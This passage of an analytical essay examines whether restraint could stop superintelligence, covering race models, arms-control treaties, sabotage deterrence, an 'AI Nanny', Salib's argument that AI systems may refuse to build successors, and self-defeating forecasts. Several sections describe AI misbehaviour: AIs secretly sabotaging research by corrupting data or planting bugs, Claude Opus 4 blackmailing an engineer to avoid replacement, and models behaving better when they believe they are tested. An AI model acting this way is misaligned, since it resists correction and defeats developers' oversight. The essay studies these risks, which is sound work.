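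Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. If two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent instead of 67. A team has a reason to take fewer precautions when it knows its rival is close behind. This counts against the hope that openness between laboratories will make them more careful.

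EA Forum's *AI race* notes that the model also applies to other technologies where the first developer gets a disproportionate share of the benefits and can speed up by relaxing precautions. The entry adds that a race between governments could make a war between great powers more likely, and such a war is itself a possible defeater.

But the model cannot show that restraint will fail, because the teams have no option to stop, so one of them always builds the AI. If that option is added, each of two teams might value a lasting agreement not to build AI at 0.6, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1 and every other outcome of the race is worth 0. In the race without information, each team has a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 50 per cent chance of safety if it wins, so racing is worth 0.25 and both would prefer the agreement.

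Each team would also be tempted to cheat. A team that secretly kept working while its rival honoured the agreement could take every precaution, finish first and get 1. If the rival discovered the cheating and the race resumed, the cheating team would be back at 0.25. With these numbers, cheating is the better choice unless the chance of discovery is above about 53 per cent.

Teams are tempted to cheat only if they believe that enough precautions would make AI safe. Suppose nobody knows how to get above a safety level of 0.5, however slowly they work. Cheating is then worth at most 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 from keeping the agreement, and neither team would cheat if it trusted the other to understand this. So a government that thinks it could make AI safe by being careful is a worse partner for a ban than one that thinks nobody can make it safe.

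### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks people who worry about AI have dismissed restraint too quickly. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she observes that one response to a machine that might seize control of the world is to build another that seizes control first and does no harm. She finds it more obvious to try to stop anyone building such machines, at least while it is unclear how dangerous they are. Matuschak's notes, also titled *Let's think about slowing down AI*, highlight her point that AI researchers are willing to try to create something like a god, yet people give up on slowing the research because coordinating people seems hard.

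Grace points to valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety reasons, including nuclear power, human cloning, the genetic modification of embryos and much medical research. For about three decades, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. No treaty bans human cloning in every country, but no country has raced to develop it. A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison after he announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls.

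There may be more cases of restraint than people realise, since a technology that nobody built leaves little for historians to study. These cases are good evidence against Vinge's claim that competition always defeats restraint, because some of the technologies would have given a country an economic advantage. But they give little support to the idea that a ban could last for centuries, because the vaccine restriction ended in the 2000s and human cloning has been a realistic prospect only since the 1990s.

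Japan may offer a precedent on the relevant timescale. After 1600 it let its gunmaking decline for more than two centuries, though historians disagree about how deliberate this was. The restraint worked while Japan's rulers controlled everyone who might have used guns against them. Japan rearmed after warships arrived in 1853 from the United States, which had never accepted the restraint.

AI is also harder to restrain than cloning, because better AI is useful to armies and companies almost immediately, while a cloned soldier would take eighteen years to grow up. A ban on superintelligence would also have to draw a line somewhere in a series of products that people already use and pay for.

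### Chips, inspections and treaties

AI's dependence on specialised chips makes a ban easier to enforce than the historical cases suggest. Training the most advanced models takes huge numbers of these chips, and very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips. A secret project would need enough electricity for a town, and it would have to steal chips or build its own chip industry. Building an industry would be slow because it takes the unwritten knowledge that Timothy B. Lee describes.

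Inspectors would have to find out what registered chips were doing without learning trade or military secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to check that the recorded steps produced the snapshots. A developer that had trained a larger model than it admitted would have to invent a record that passed this test. The inspectors would also need to know where the chips were, so proposals of this kind usually begin with tracking them from the factory.

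In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a draft international agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the computing power used to train AI and track AI chips. The agreement would also forbid research that advanced towards superintelligence or made compliance harder to verify. The researchers thought that it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that later progress in AI could weaken it. They also said that the political will for it did not yet exist.

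The ban on research is the hardest part to enforce and probably the most important. Suppose a treaty sets its computing limit a thousand times below what AI++ would need, and researchers halve the computing needed for any given capability every two years. Ten halvings reduce it by a factor of about a thousand, so AI++ would be possible within the limit after 20 years. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually be regulating ordinary computers. A treaty that controls only chips could therefore delay AI++ by decades. To delay it by centuries, governments would also have to stop people from discovering and sharing better algorithms, which is hard because people can do that work on a blackboard.

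The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a warning about signing first and checking later. It has no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons programme for years after joining. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, with a worse result if the secret project succeeded. (Inspectors who looked only for large data centres might also miss a project that had found a way to do without one.)

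### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rival states could restrain one another without a treaty. If a state saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI, it would sabotage the project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Since every government could foresee this, none would have much reason to try. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

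This reverses Vinge's argument, because the fear that someone else will build superintelligence first becomes a reason to stop them. It also removes the need for trust, since two governments that would never open their laboratories to each other might still deter each other with the threat of airstrikes.

Critics question the comparison with nuclear weapons. A government retaliates after a nuclear attack, when there is little doubt that it has happened. Saboteurs would have to act before the rival succeeded, relying on evidence from spies about how capable an unfinished system was. They might be too late if they waited for certainty, especially if the step from AI+ to AI++ took days, but acting early might mean attacking an ordinary commercial data centre. The target could also spread its computing over many sites, put it underground, or keep copies of its models elsewhere.

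Even successful sabotage mostly delays a project, since the engineers keep their knowledge. If a destroyed data centre took two years to replace, rivals would need about 100 attacks to hold a determined state back for 200 years. If each attack had a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the chance of at least one war would be about 87 per cent. Deterrence could make the attacks unnecessary only if the threat stayed believable for all 200 years, and it would stop working if the rivals decided to build AI++ together.

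I find deterrence by sabotage more plausible as support for a treaty than as a substitute for one. Governments that could credibly threaten each other's data centres would have a reason to accept inspections, because inspections would protect compliant data centres from attack.

### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed that a machine should enforce restraint. The system would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which makes it AI+ but not AI++. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a large force of robots. Its goals would include preventing any technology that threatened its mission, and it would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. After at most 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

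Goertzel argues for this from five premises. Halting the advance of technology is impractical. As technology advances, small groups can do more damage, and people become less able to monitor them. Building a nanny is much easier than building an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity. A permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable, so the nanny has a time limit.

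In a later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel presents the AI nanny as one way Chalmers's motivational defeaters might come about. The paper allows for a nanny that prevents the singularity forever as well as one that only delays it. The 200-year version is designed to delay it. A nanny installed in 2080 would have to hand over to a more intelligent system by 2280, perhaps still within the centuries that Chalmers's conclusion allows. Goertzel admits that the figure of 200 years is arbitrary.

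His first premise is in tension with his case for the nanny. He thinks restraint by governments is hopeless because if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would treat this as an opportunity. Yet he concedes that installing a nanny would require either one party to impose it on everyone or the most powerful governments to cooperate more than they do today. Governments that could cooperate that much might also be able to manage a ban. The nanny still has an advantage, because they would need to cooperate only once. A working nanny would keep the yearly risk of collapse low by itself, whereas a treaty would have to survive every election and coup for two centuries.

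Chalmers takes the proposal seriously but doubts that the nanny would be ready in time, because building one is harder than building an ordinary AI system of the same intelligence. He expects that by the time people have built a nanny at level n, an ordinary system at level n + 1 will exist and make the nanny obsolete. A worldwide project with far more resources than any other might avoid this, but it is far from clear that people could organise one. A single breakaway group that finished first could make the outcome worse than if nobody had tried to build a nanny.

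Goertzel considers the objection that someone might create a system smarter than the nanny. He replies that the nanny would be significantly smarter than people, so stopping them would be like supervising a room full of chimpanzees. That reply addresses the period after the nanny takes charge, while Chalmers's objection is about the period before.

The objection is strong, but it assumes that the more intelligent system would win. A slightly less intelligent nanny that controlled the power stations, robot factories and surveillance systems might easily shut down a cleverer rival in a laboratory, much as police arrest people who are cleverer than they are. The objection also assumes that adding the nanny's safeguards takes longer than advancing by one level. If a level takes five years and the safeguards take one, the nanny would be ready four years before the next level is reached. Chalmers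 allows in his original paper that an AI+ determined to create greater AI+ might be blocked by other AI+ systems if it was not the first.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raise another objection, which seems more damaging to me. As LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarises it, programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel disagrees, because a nanny would not have to preserve its goals while redesigning itself. That removes one hard problem, but the nanny would still need goals that did not go wrong when a very powerful system pursued them for 200 years, and he admits that specifying these has no perfect solution. People who knew how to specify them would have less need of a nanny, and a nanny built without that knowledge might itself cause a catastrophe.

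Goertzel's proposed "AI Nanny" restricts its own growth because its designers programmed it to. AI systems might also refrain from building successors for reasons of their own.

### Bans with a condition for ending

Few proposals for restraint are meant to last forever. The AI nanny proposal has a time limit, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a prohibition that would end if researchers solved the safety problem and the public agreed. A ban like this can end because it collapses or because its conditions are met, so an estimate of how long it will last has to include both possibilities.

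Suppose a ban has a 0.1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and researchers have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of finding a way to make AI++ safe. The ban then has about a 30 per cent chance of lasting 200 years, compared with 82 per cent with the risk of collapse alone. About five in six of the bans that end would end because the researchers succeeded. In those cases, AI++ would arrive late but within the centuries that Chalmers allows, and it would be much less dangerous than if the ban had collapsed.

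If AI++ cannot be made safe, the 82 per cent figure applies again, provided that nobody wrongly concludes that the researchers have succeeded. A well-enforced ban of this kind is therefore likely to prevent superintelligence only if the safety problem has no solution, or none that people can find in a couple of centuries.

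## Restraint by AI systems that fear their own successors

An AI system that could build a more capable one would face the same problem people face now, because the new system might not share its builder's goals. If aligning the new system is hard enough, a cautious AI would not build it, and the danger of AI would itself prevent superintelligence. Chalmers allows for this when he says that AI+ systems might realise that creating successors is not in their interests. The legal scholar Peter Salib develops this idea into a full argument. The argument requires that aligning a successor be too hard for AI systems as well as for people. It also requires AI systems to have some say in whether anyone builds the successor, and so far they have almost none.

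### Why an AI might not want a successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, takes the standard case for AI risk and changes the builder. He assumes that alignment is hard, that any level of capability can go with any goals, and that survival, power and resources help with nearly any goal. None of this requires the builder to be human. Suppose an AI whose goal is to make paperclips builds a more capable AI and tells it to collect the world's steel. The steel collector starts dismantling the hardware that the paperclip maker runs on. When the paperclip maker tries to disable it, the steel collector destroys its creator. (Salib writes of AI systems "fearing" successors, but he means only that they would act as if they did.)

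An AI that wants to make paperclips could build a more capable successor with the same goal, but it would have to solve the problem of aligning that successor to itself. *Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav, describes this problem. Salib thinks it is roughly as hard for machines as alignment is for people.

An AI system that copies its goal into a successor can create a rival. If the first system gets credit only for paperclips that it makes itself, a successor with the same rule will get credit only for its own paperclips, and the two will compete for metal. The first system could avoid this by having both systems maximise a single shared score. But a trained system may not care about the score it was trained on. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet few people would agree to starve in return for more fertile descendants. Similarly, a system rewarded for making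 paperclips might come to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same score, might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but it would be a disaster by the first system's standards.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and they have produced it in experiments. In one that Salib describes, an AI received rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. The training environments always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers put the AI in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

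An AI that understood this would try to copy its actual goals and ignore the score. It would first have to find those goals among billions of parameters, a problem human alignment researchers have not yet solved.

### The order in which abilities appear

An AI system might have a good reason to stop but not notice it. Salib therefore considers three abilities: recognizing the risk in a more capable system, improving itself, and aligning the improved version. An AI's behavior depends on the order in which it gains them.

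| Order | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then waits | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| Align, then the other two in either order | Improves as soon as it can | High |

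He thinks the order in the top row is by far the most likely, because systems should usually gain easier abilities first. To see the risk, a system must know that it has goals and that a better system could have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be an expert in machine learning. Aligning a successor is harder still, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system with the wrong goals than one with the right goals. Human abilities fit this pattern, since most people can understand the danger in a *Terminator* film, a small number can improve on the best existing AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

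Salib predicts that, if AI systems have any say, AI progress will level off at roughly human ability until somebody solves alignment. In Chalmers's terms, this would be a motivational defeater between AI and AI+, because the systems could build something more intelligent but would choose not to.

A narrow system might be an exception to the ranking. It could excel at machine-learning research without representing its own goals, just as a chess program can excel at chess. Salib calls such systems a serious danger but doesn't count their work as *self*-improvement, because people would be directing it. That is a reasonable way to define his subject, but the singularity argument requires only that somebody builds AI++, even if people do it with a narrow research tool.

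### Hard for people, easier for machines

The argument seems to pose a dilemma for anyone who expects a dangerous intelligence explosion. An AI that wants to preserve its goals will not build a successor if alignment is hard. If alignment is easy, it may build one, but people should then be able to align AI too, so the danger is smaller. *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, a short online essay, concludes that a misaligned fast takeoff is impossible unless people can build a misaligned agent that can solve alignment.

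That exception could easily be the normal case. Alignment might be too hard for the best human researchers but manageable for an AI+, which is by definition more intelligent than any of them. People would then build a misaligned AI+, which would align its successors to itself. This is the worst case for people, and the AI+'s caution would do little to prevent AI++.

Salib considers systems that learn to align successors before they learn to improve on existing AI. He replies that this order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people, who can already improve AI, would probably be about to solve alignment too. But this reply doesn't cover a system that people have made more intelligent than themselves. Salib accepts that if people push AI to superhuman levels, those systems would probably solve alignment first and then build successors that don't serve human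 interests. His argument is therefore much stronger for human-level AI than for AI+.

AI systems may also be able to pass on their goals in ways that people cannot. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a language model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy came to name the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The effect depended on both models having the same starting point. So a model can pass on a preference without anyone finding where its parameters encode that preference. However, the second model was no more capable than the first, and a liking for owls is much simpler than a complete set of goals.

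### Safer ways to improve

When Salib posted a shorter version of his paper on the Alignment Forum, several commenters objected that a system can improve without creating a new mind that takes charge. People take stimulants and practise better habits of thought without much fear for their values. An AI could get faster processors, gather more knowledge or train narrow systems for particular jobs. It could make copies of itself that are not allowed to copy themselves, and delete them soon afterwards so that their goals could not drift far. It could change itself gradually, check its goals after each change and restore a backup if something went wrong.

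Salib agreed that some improvements are less risky but thought they were also less likely to transform a system's abilities. He replied to the point about backups that a system whose goals had changed would want to keep its new goals, so it would not restore the old version. His longer paper adds that improving the hardware might require building a chip factory, which people could notice, and that a mind running much faster might develop different priorities.

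The reply about backups assumes that the changed system decides whether to restore the old one. An AI could leave that decision to an unchanged copy, which would still have the original goals. The copy would then have to supervise a more capable system that might deceive it, the same problem people face in supervising AI. If the change is small enough, though, the difference in ability might not matter.

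Small risks compound over many steps. If each step has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the system's goals, the chance that they survive ten steps is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per step, it is about 90 per cent. A system might therefore accept one improvement but refuse to begin a series of ten. Chalmers's proof of the amplification premise relies on such a series, since it reaches AI++ by adding many small gains. But a few safe improvements could make a system better at alignment research, which might make later steps safer.

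### Systems that would take the risk

Whether a system should build a successor also depends on what will happen to its goals if it doesn't. Let an aligned successor be worth 1 by the standard of the system's present goals, and a misaligned successor 0. Let *v* be the value of building nothing, and *p* the probability that a successor would be aligned. Building is then worth *p* on average, so the system should build if

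p > v

A system whose position is secure might have *v* = 0.5 and would refuse to build a successor at *p* = 0.2. If it expected people to replace it next month with a model that had different goals, *v* might be only 0.05, and building would be the better choice at the same *p*.

Salib points out that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones, and he treats this as an extra reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. But if a system could not obstruct that research, the threat of replacement would give it a reason to risk building its own successor, which complicates his argument.

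Other systems might not try to preserve their goals. If a system's only goal is to follow instructions, it achieves that goal by building a successor when someone tells it to. A system that cares only about its current task has no reason to worry about what a successor does later. A system might also decide, on reflection, that it would rather have different goals, a possibility raised in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

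*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues, contrary to Salib, that AI systems able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost any goal. The disagreement is partly about how they would do it. The essay is about systems that understand and edit their own parameters, or that design a more comprehensible kind of AI. Such systems would already have solved much of the problem of aligning their successors. Salib mainly considers systems that train successors by today's methods without understanding what the training produces. People learned to train capable models long before they could explain how those models work, so Salib may be right about the first systems able to improve themselves, even if the essay is right about later ones.

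### Whether reluctant systems could stop everyone else

A reluctant AI might still build a successor if it expected another AI to build one first. Salib thinks AI systems could handle this competition better than people do. They might show each other their code, identical copies could predict each other's choices, and there may be very few AI systems at first. He adds that the situation could be a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to hold back as long as the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building a successor regardless of what the others do.

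Showing each other their code would help the systems only if they could understand it, which Salib concedes may be a hard problem. A system that could reliably read a rival's goals from its parameters could probably use the same method to check a successor's goals, and would then have much less reason to hold back. Cooperation between identical copies doesn't have this difficulty.

A defender of the singularity argument could reply that a singularity requires only one AI+ that greatly values building more intelligent systems. Chalmers thinks this may well be right if that system comes first, but other AI+ systems might block it if it comes later.

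Suppose there are ten AI+ systems, each with a 90 per cent chance of being unwilling to build a successor. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are unwilling is only about 35 per cent, so the outcome probably depends on whether the unwilling systems can stop the others. If all ten are copies of one model, they will probably make the same choice, and the chance that all ten are unwilling stays close to 90 per cent.

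People can also build the successor themselves or order a reluctant AI to help. Salib suggests that AI systems might secretly stop them by corrupting data, adding bugs to code or producing false results that waste their time. That would be active prevention in Chalmers's sense. But developers who found out could retrain the model or switch to another one, and each time they would select for systems willing to build successors. The sabotage could last only if the systems hid it well or had enough power to defy their developers. People would then be safe from superintelligence but would already have lost control of AI research.

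### Chalmers's cautious intelligence explosion

Chalmers suggests that developers deliberately design the first AI and AI+ systems to place a strong negative value on creating further systems. Each new generation would start with the same aversion, and people could study it before deciding whether to allow the next. He calls this a "cautious intelligence explosion" and admits that it is very far from foolproof.

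This proposal is meant to delay AI++. Spending five years studying each of ten generations would add 50 years, which is compatible with the amplification premise because it allows decades. The delay would become a defeater if people never approved another generation, though people would then be making the final decision.

This restraint could also become a defeater by accident, depending on what the systems are averse to. An AI averse only to creating successors itself would leave people free to create them, but one averse to successors existing at all would have a reason to stop people too. If it were powerful enough, it might stop them permanently, whereas Goertzel's 200-year AI nanny would eventually have to hand over control to a more intelligent system.

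The aversion might also fail when people need it. Chalmers warns that in a crisis, saving the world might require creating a powerful successor immediately, with no time to get its values right. Developers would have to instil the aversion through training, which can produce goals that nobody intended. For example, a system might learn to avoid creating successors only when people are watching. Still, one specific aversion is probably easier to instil than all of human values, and people could test it before the system was capable enough to do much damage.

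### AI systems that already help build their successors

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously. The company says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but its models already do much of that work under human direction.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company acknowledges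 the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

This help seems to speed up development. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that the autumn review found Anthropic's progress to be roughly twice as fast as a year earlier (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8 times). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but considered that share highly uncertain. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. The company removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions properly.

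Progress at Anthropic shows no sign of the plateau that Salib predicted, although AI abilities have developed in roughly the order he expected. In 2024 he noted that GPT-4 could explain the argument for AI risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Models have since become much more useful for that research, and nobody has solved alignment. On his account, AI systems that can improve AI should now be holding back, but the company's progress has sped up.

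But Salib's prediction applies only if AI systems have a say in whether their successors are built, and these systems have very little. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. An agent that fixes one fault in a training program also doesn't decide whether a successor should exist. The 2026 figures make Salib's defeater less likely, because people may be able to do most of the work of building a more capable system with AI that never faces that decision. They don't refute his claim about what an independent AI would choose.

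Handing more AI development to AI systems could also make their successors harder to align. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* reports Anthropic's warning that occasional misalignment in current models could become more common and harder to understand as those models build the next generation. An AI that wanted its successors to keep its goals would have the same reason to worry.

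### Tests of how models respond to replacement

Some experiments have tested whether models resist replacement by a successor. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had it act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

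Claude Opus 4 made this threat more often when the emails implied that the new system had different values, as Salib's argument would predict. But it still did so in 84 per cent of runs when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared Claude's values. A model that cared only about achieving its goals should have welcomed that replacement. Salib says that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a more powerful system perfectly aligned to its priorities.

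Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few options besides blackmail and accepting replacement, so the 84 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often models resist in ordinary use. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues found similar behaviour in models from other companies. They also found that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs in which it stated that it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

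A model's own account of its wishes is even weaker evidence. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* reports that the free version of ChatGPT, when asked in the summer of 2025 how it would like to be different, said it would like, among other things, to remember previous conversations better. The essay gives this answer little weight because language models will also claim to be hungry.

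The blackmail experiments test whether a model resists a decision people have already made, whereas Salib's argument is about whether an AI would build a successor. A model might resist replacement but willingly help train a successor that would run alongside it. Researchers could test Salib's argument more directly by asking a model to help train a more capable system, varying whether that system would share the model's goals, and measuring whether the quality of the model's work changed. If the work got worse when the goals differed, that would be evidence for the reluctance Salib predicts, though developers who saw the result would probably try to train the reluctance away.

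## Warnings that change the outcome they predict

In Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), a traveller finds a country that gave up modern machinery centuries earlier, after a professor wrote a treatise arguing that machines would one day supplant humanity. The professor feared how quickly machines were changing, rather than any machine of his own time, and thought it safer to stop them early. The Erewhonians believed him, destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years and made further invention a crime. A civil war followed. The traveller hears that the opponents of machinery invented several new weapons to win it, and that the war halved the population.

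Butler had tried out the idea in an 1863 newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines", a century before Good's paper. Machines never supplanted the Erewhonians, perhaps because of the treatise. But nobody in the country can know whether the professor was right, because they destroyed the machines that would have tested his prediction.

Anyone who warns about superintelligence today could end up in the professor's position. If people act on a warning, its prediction may fail, and the warning is then hard to tell from a false alarm. A warning can also make matters worse by drawing people into building the technology or by becoming part of the text that AI models learn from.

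### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagines a healthy bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that it is insolvent, its depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to act in ways that make it true. He contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

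Merton mentions the reverse of a self-fulfilling prophecy only in a footnote, where he calls it a "suicidal prophecy". It is now usually called a self-defeating prediction, one that would have come true if people had not heard it and acted on it. Karl Popper called a prediction's influence on events the "Oedipus effect", which *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists among several later labels for Merton's idea. The Oedipus myth shows how trying to prevent a prediction can fulfil it. A father hears that his son will kill him and abandons the child, so they do not recognise each other when they meet years later, and the son kills him.

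Merton's bank either fails or survives, but a forecast of AI++ is a probability, so it can be partly self-defeating. If a forecast of 0.8 frightens people into enough restraint to lower the chance to 0.5, AI++ may still arrive. This problem affects only the unconditional forecast, because the singularity argument's conclusion already assumes that no defeaters, such as restraint, occur.

### Forecasts that remain correct after people react

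The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a separate paper, showed that people's reactions to a forecast do not necessarily invalidate it. Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices, while Simon studied election polls, which can lead voters to join the apparent winner or rally to the apparent loser.

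Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give a simple version of the proof. Let f be the forecast that someone publishes and R(f) the outcome after people have reacted to it, both between 0 and 1. A published forecast is correct if

R(f) = f

The gap between outcome and forecast, R(f) − f, cannot be negative at f = 0 or positive at f = 1, because every outcome lies between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, the gap must be zero for some forecast from 0 to 1. That forecast comes true even after everyone has read it. Simon's argument also works as a drawing. Any line drawn across a square from the left side to the right, without lifting the pencil, must touch the diagonal.

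Suppose AI++ would have a chance of 0.8 if nobody published a forecast, and that publishing f causes restraint in proportion to f, so that

R(f) = 0.8 × (1 − 0.5f)

A forecaster who publishes a 0.8 chance of AI++ frightens people enough to lower the chance to 0.48. If she then publishes 0.48, people relax and the chance rises to 0.61. Her next two corrections bring it to 0.56 and then 0.58, and she gradually approaches 0.57, the only forecast that remains correct once published. Publishing her forecasts has lowered the chance from 0.8 to 0.57.

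She could find 0.57 without trial and error only if she knew R, including how far people would believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this requirement stringent and points out that forecasters may never find the correct figure even though it exists. If people reacted half as strongly as she expected, publishing 0.57 would lead to a chance of 0.69, and the self-confirming figure would be 0.67.

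### When every forecast is wrong

Now suppose that governments ban AI++ if the published forecast is above 0.6 and do nothing otherwise. The ban cuts the chance from 0.8 to 0.1. No published forecast can be accurate, because any figure above 0.6 leads to a chance of 0.1 and any other figure leaves it at 0.8. The theorem doesn't apply because the reaction jumps at 0.6.

Real restraint often has jumps of this kind, since a legislature passes a bill or rejects it. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the sociologist Richard Henshel among critics who think continuous reactions are so unrealistic that the theorem rarely applies. The objection is weaker when the forecast is a probability and nobody knows exactly where the jump is. Suppose the chance of a ban rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 0.5 to certainty at 0.7. The chance of AI++ then falls steadily from 0.8 to 0.1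 over the same range. A forecast of about 0.57 is correct, and the chance of a ban at that forecast is one in three. But the forecaster could not find this figure by publishing 0.8 and correcting herself each time, because her forecasts would alternate between 0.1 and 0.8 forever.

Continuity is not always enough in richer models either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

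More than one forecast can also be correct. Suppose investors fund AI heavily only if the published chance of AI++ is at least 0.5. The true chance is 0.7 if they do and 0.2 if they don't. The forecaster would be correct if she published either 0.2 or 0.7, so she cannot use accuracy to choose between them, and her choice helps determine whether AI++ arrives.

A reward for accuracy may bias that choice. A common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. A forecast f that confirms itself has an expected error of f × (1 − f), which is 0.16 at 0.2 and 0.21 at 0.7. The forecaster would therefore score better by publishing 0.2, whatever she thought of superintelligence. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines ways to avoid this incentive. In one, the forecaster treats the current outcome as fixed, adjusts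 the forecast to match it, and repeats. She would end at 0.2 if she started at 0.3, and at 0.7 if she started at 0.6, so her starting point would determine the result instead of her score.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) drops the assumption of continuity and shows that a forecast can match the outcome it causes and still have the largest possible error. For example, if people always made an event exactly as likely as forecast, forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would all be correct, but 0.5 would leave everyone as uncertain as possible.

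Palacio-Vera distinguishes two kinds of people to explain why some predictions defeat themselves and others fulfil themselves. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. Forecasts of AI++ reach both kinds. A government that regulates AI because it expects nobody else to do so is a hermit, and one that races because it expects its rivals to race is a tracker. A forecast that superintelligence is coming should therefore partly defeat itself if most of its readers are hermits, and partly fulfil itself if most are trackers.

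### Warnings that contain an "if"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional claim, so it would be no less true if their readers persuaded every government to ban superintelligence and nobody built it. An alignment breakthrough that made superintelligence safe to build would not refute it either, because in the book they limit the claim to superintelligence built with something like today's techniques and understanding. The drawback is that the only direct test of the claim is to build such a superintelligence, which they are trying to prevent.

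*AI 2027*, a scenario the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is more exposed because it gives dates. They say they aimed for accuracy and also hope to start a broad conversation about where AI is heading and how to steer it towards a good future. These aims can conflict, because if the conversation changes policy enough, the events in the scenario won't happen.

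The scenario partly allows for this by having two endings, which diverge when a committee overseeing the leading company must decide how to handle a system that appears to be misaligned. In one ending, the company carries on and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it slows down and replaces the system with safer ones. Superintelligence arrives in both, so heeding the warning only delays it and does not act as a defeater. To judge the scenario fairly, a reader could give more weight to the parts that its publication was unlikely to affect, such as the pace of technical progress, than to its account of what governments and companies decide.

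### Prophecies of doom that are supposed to fail

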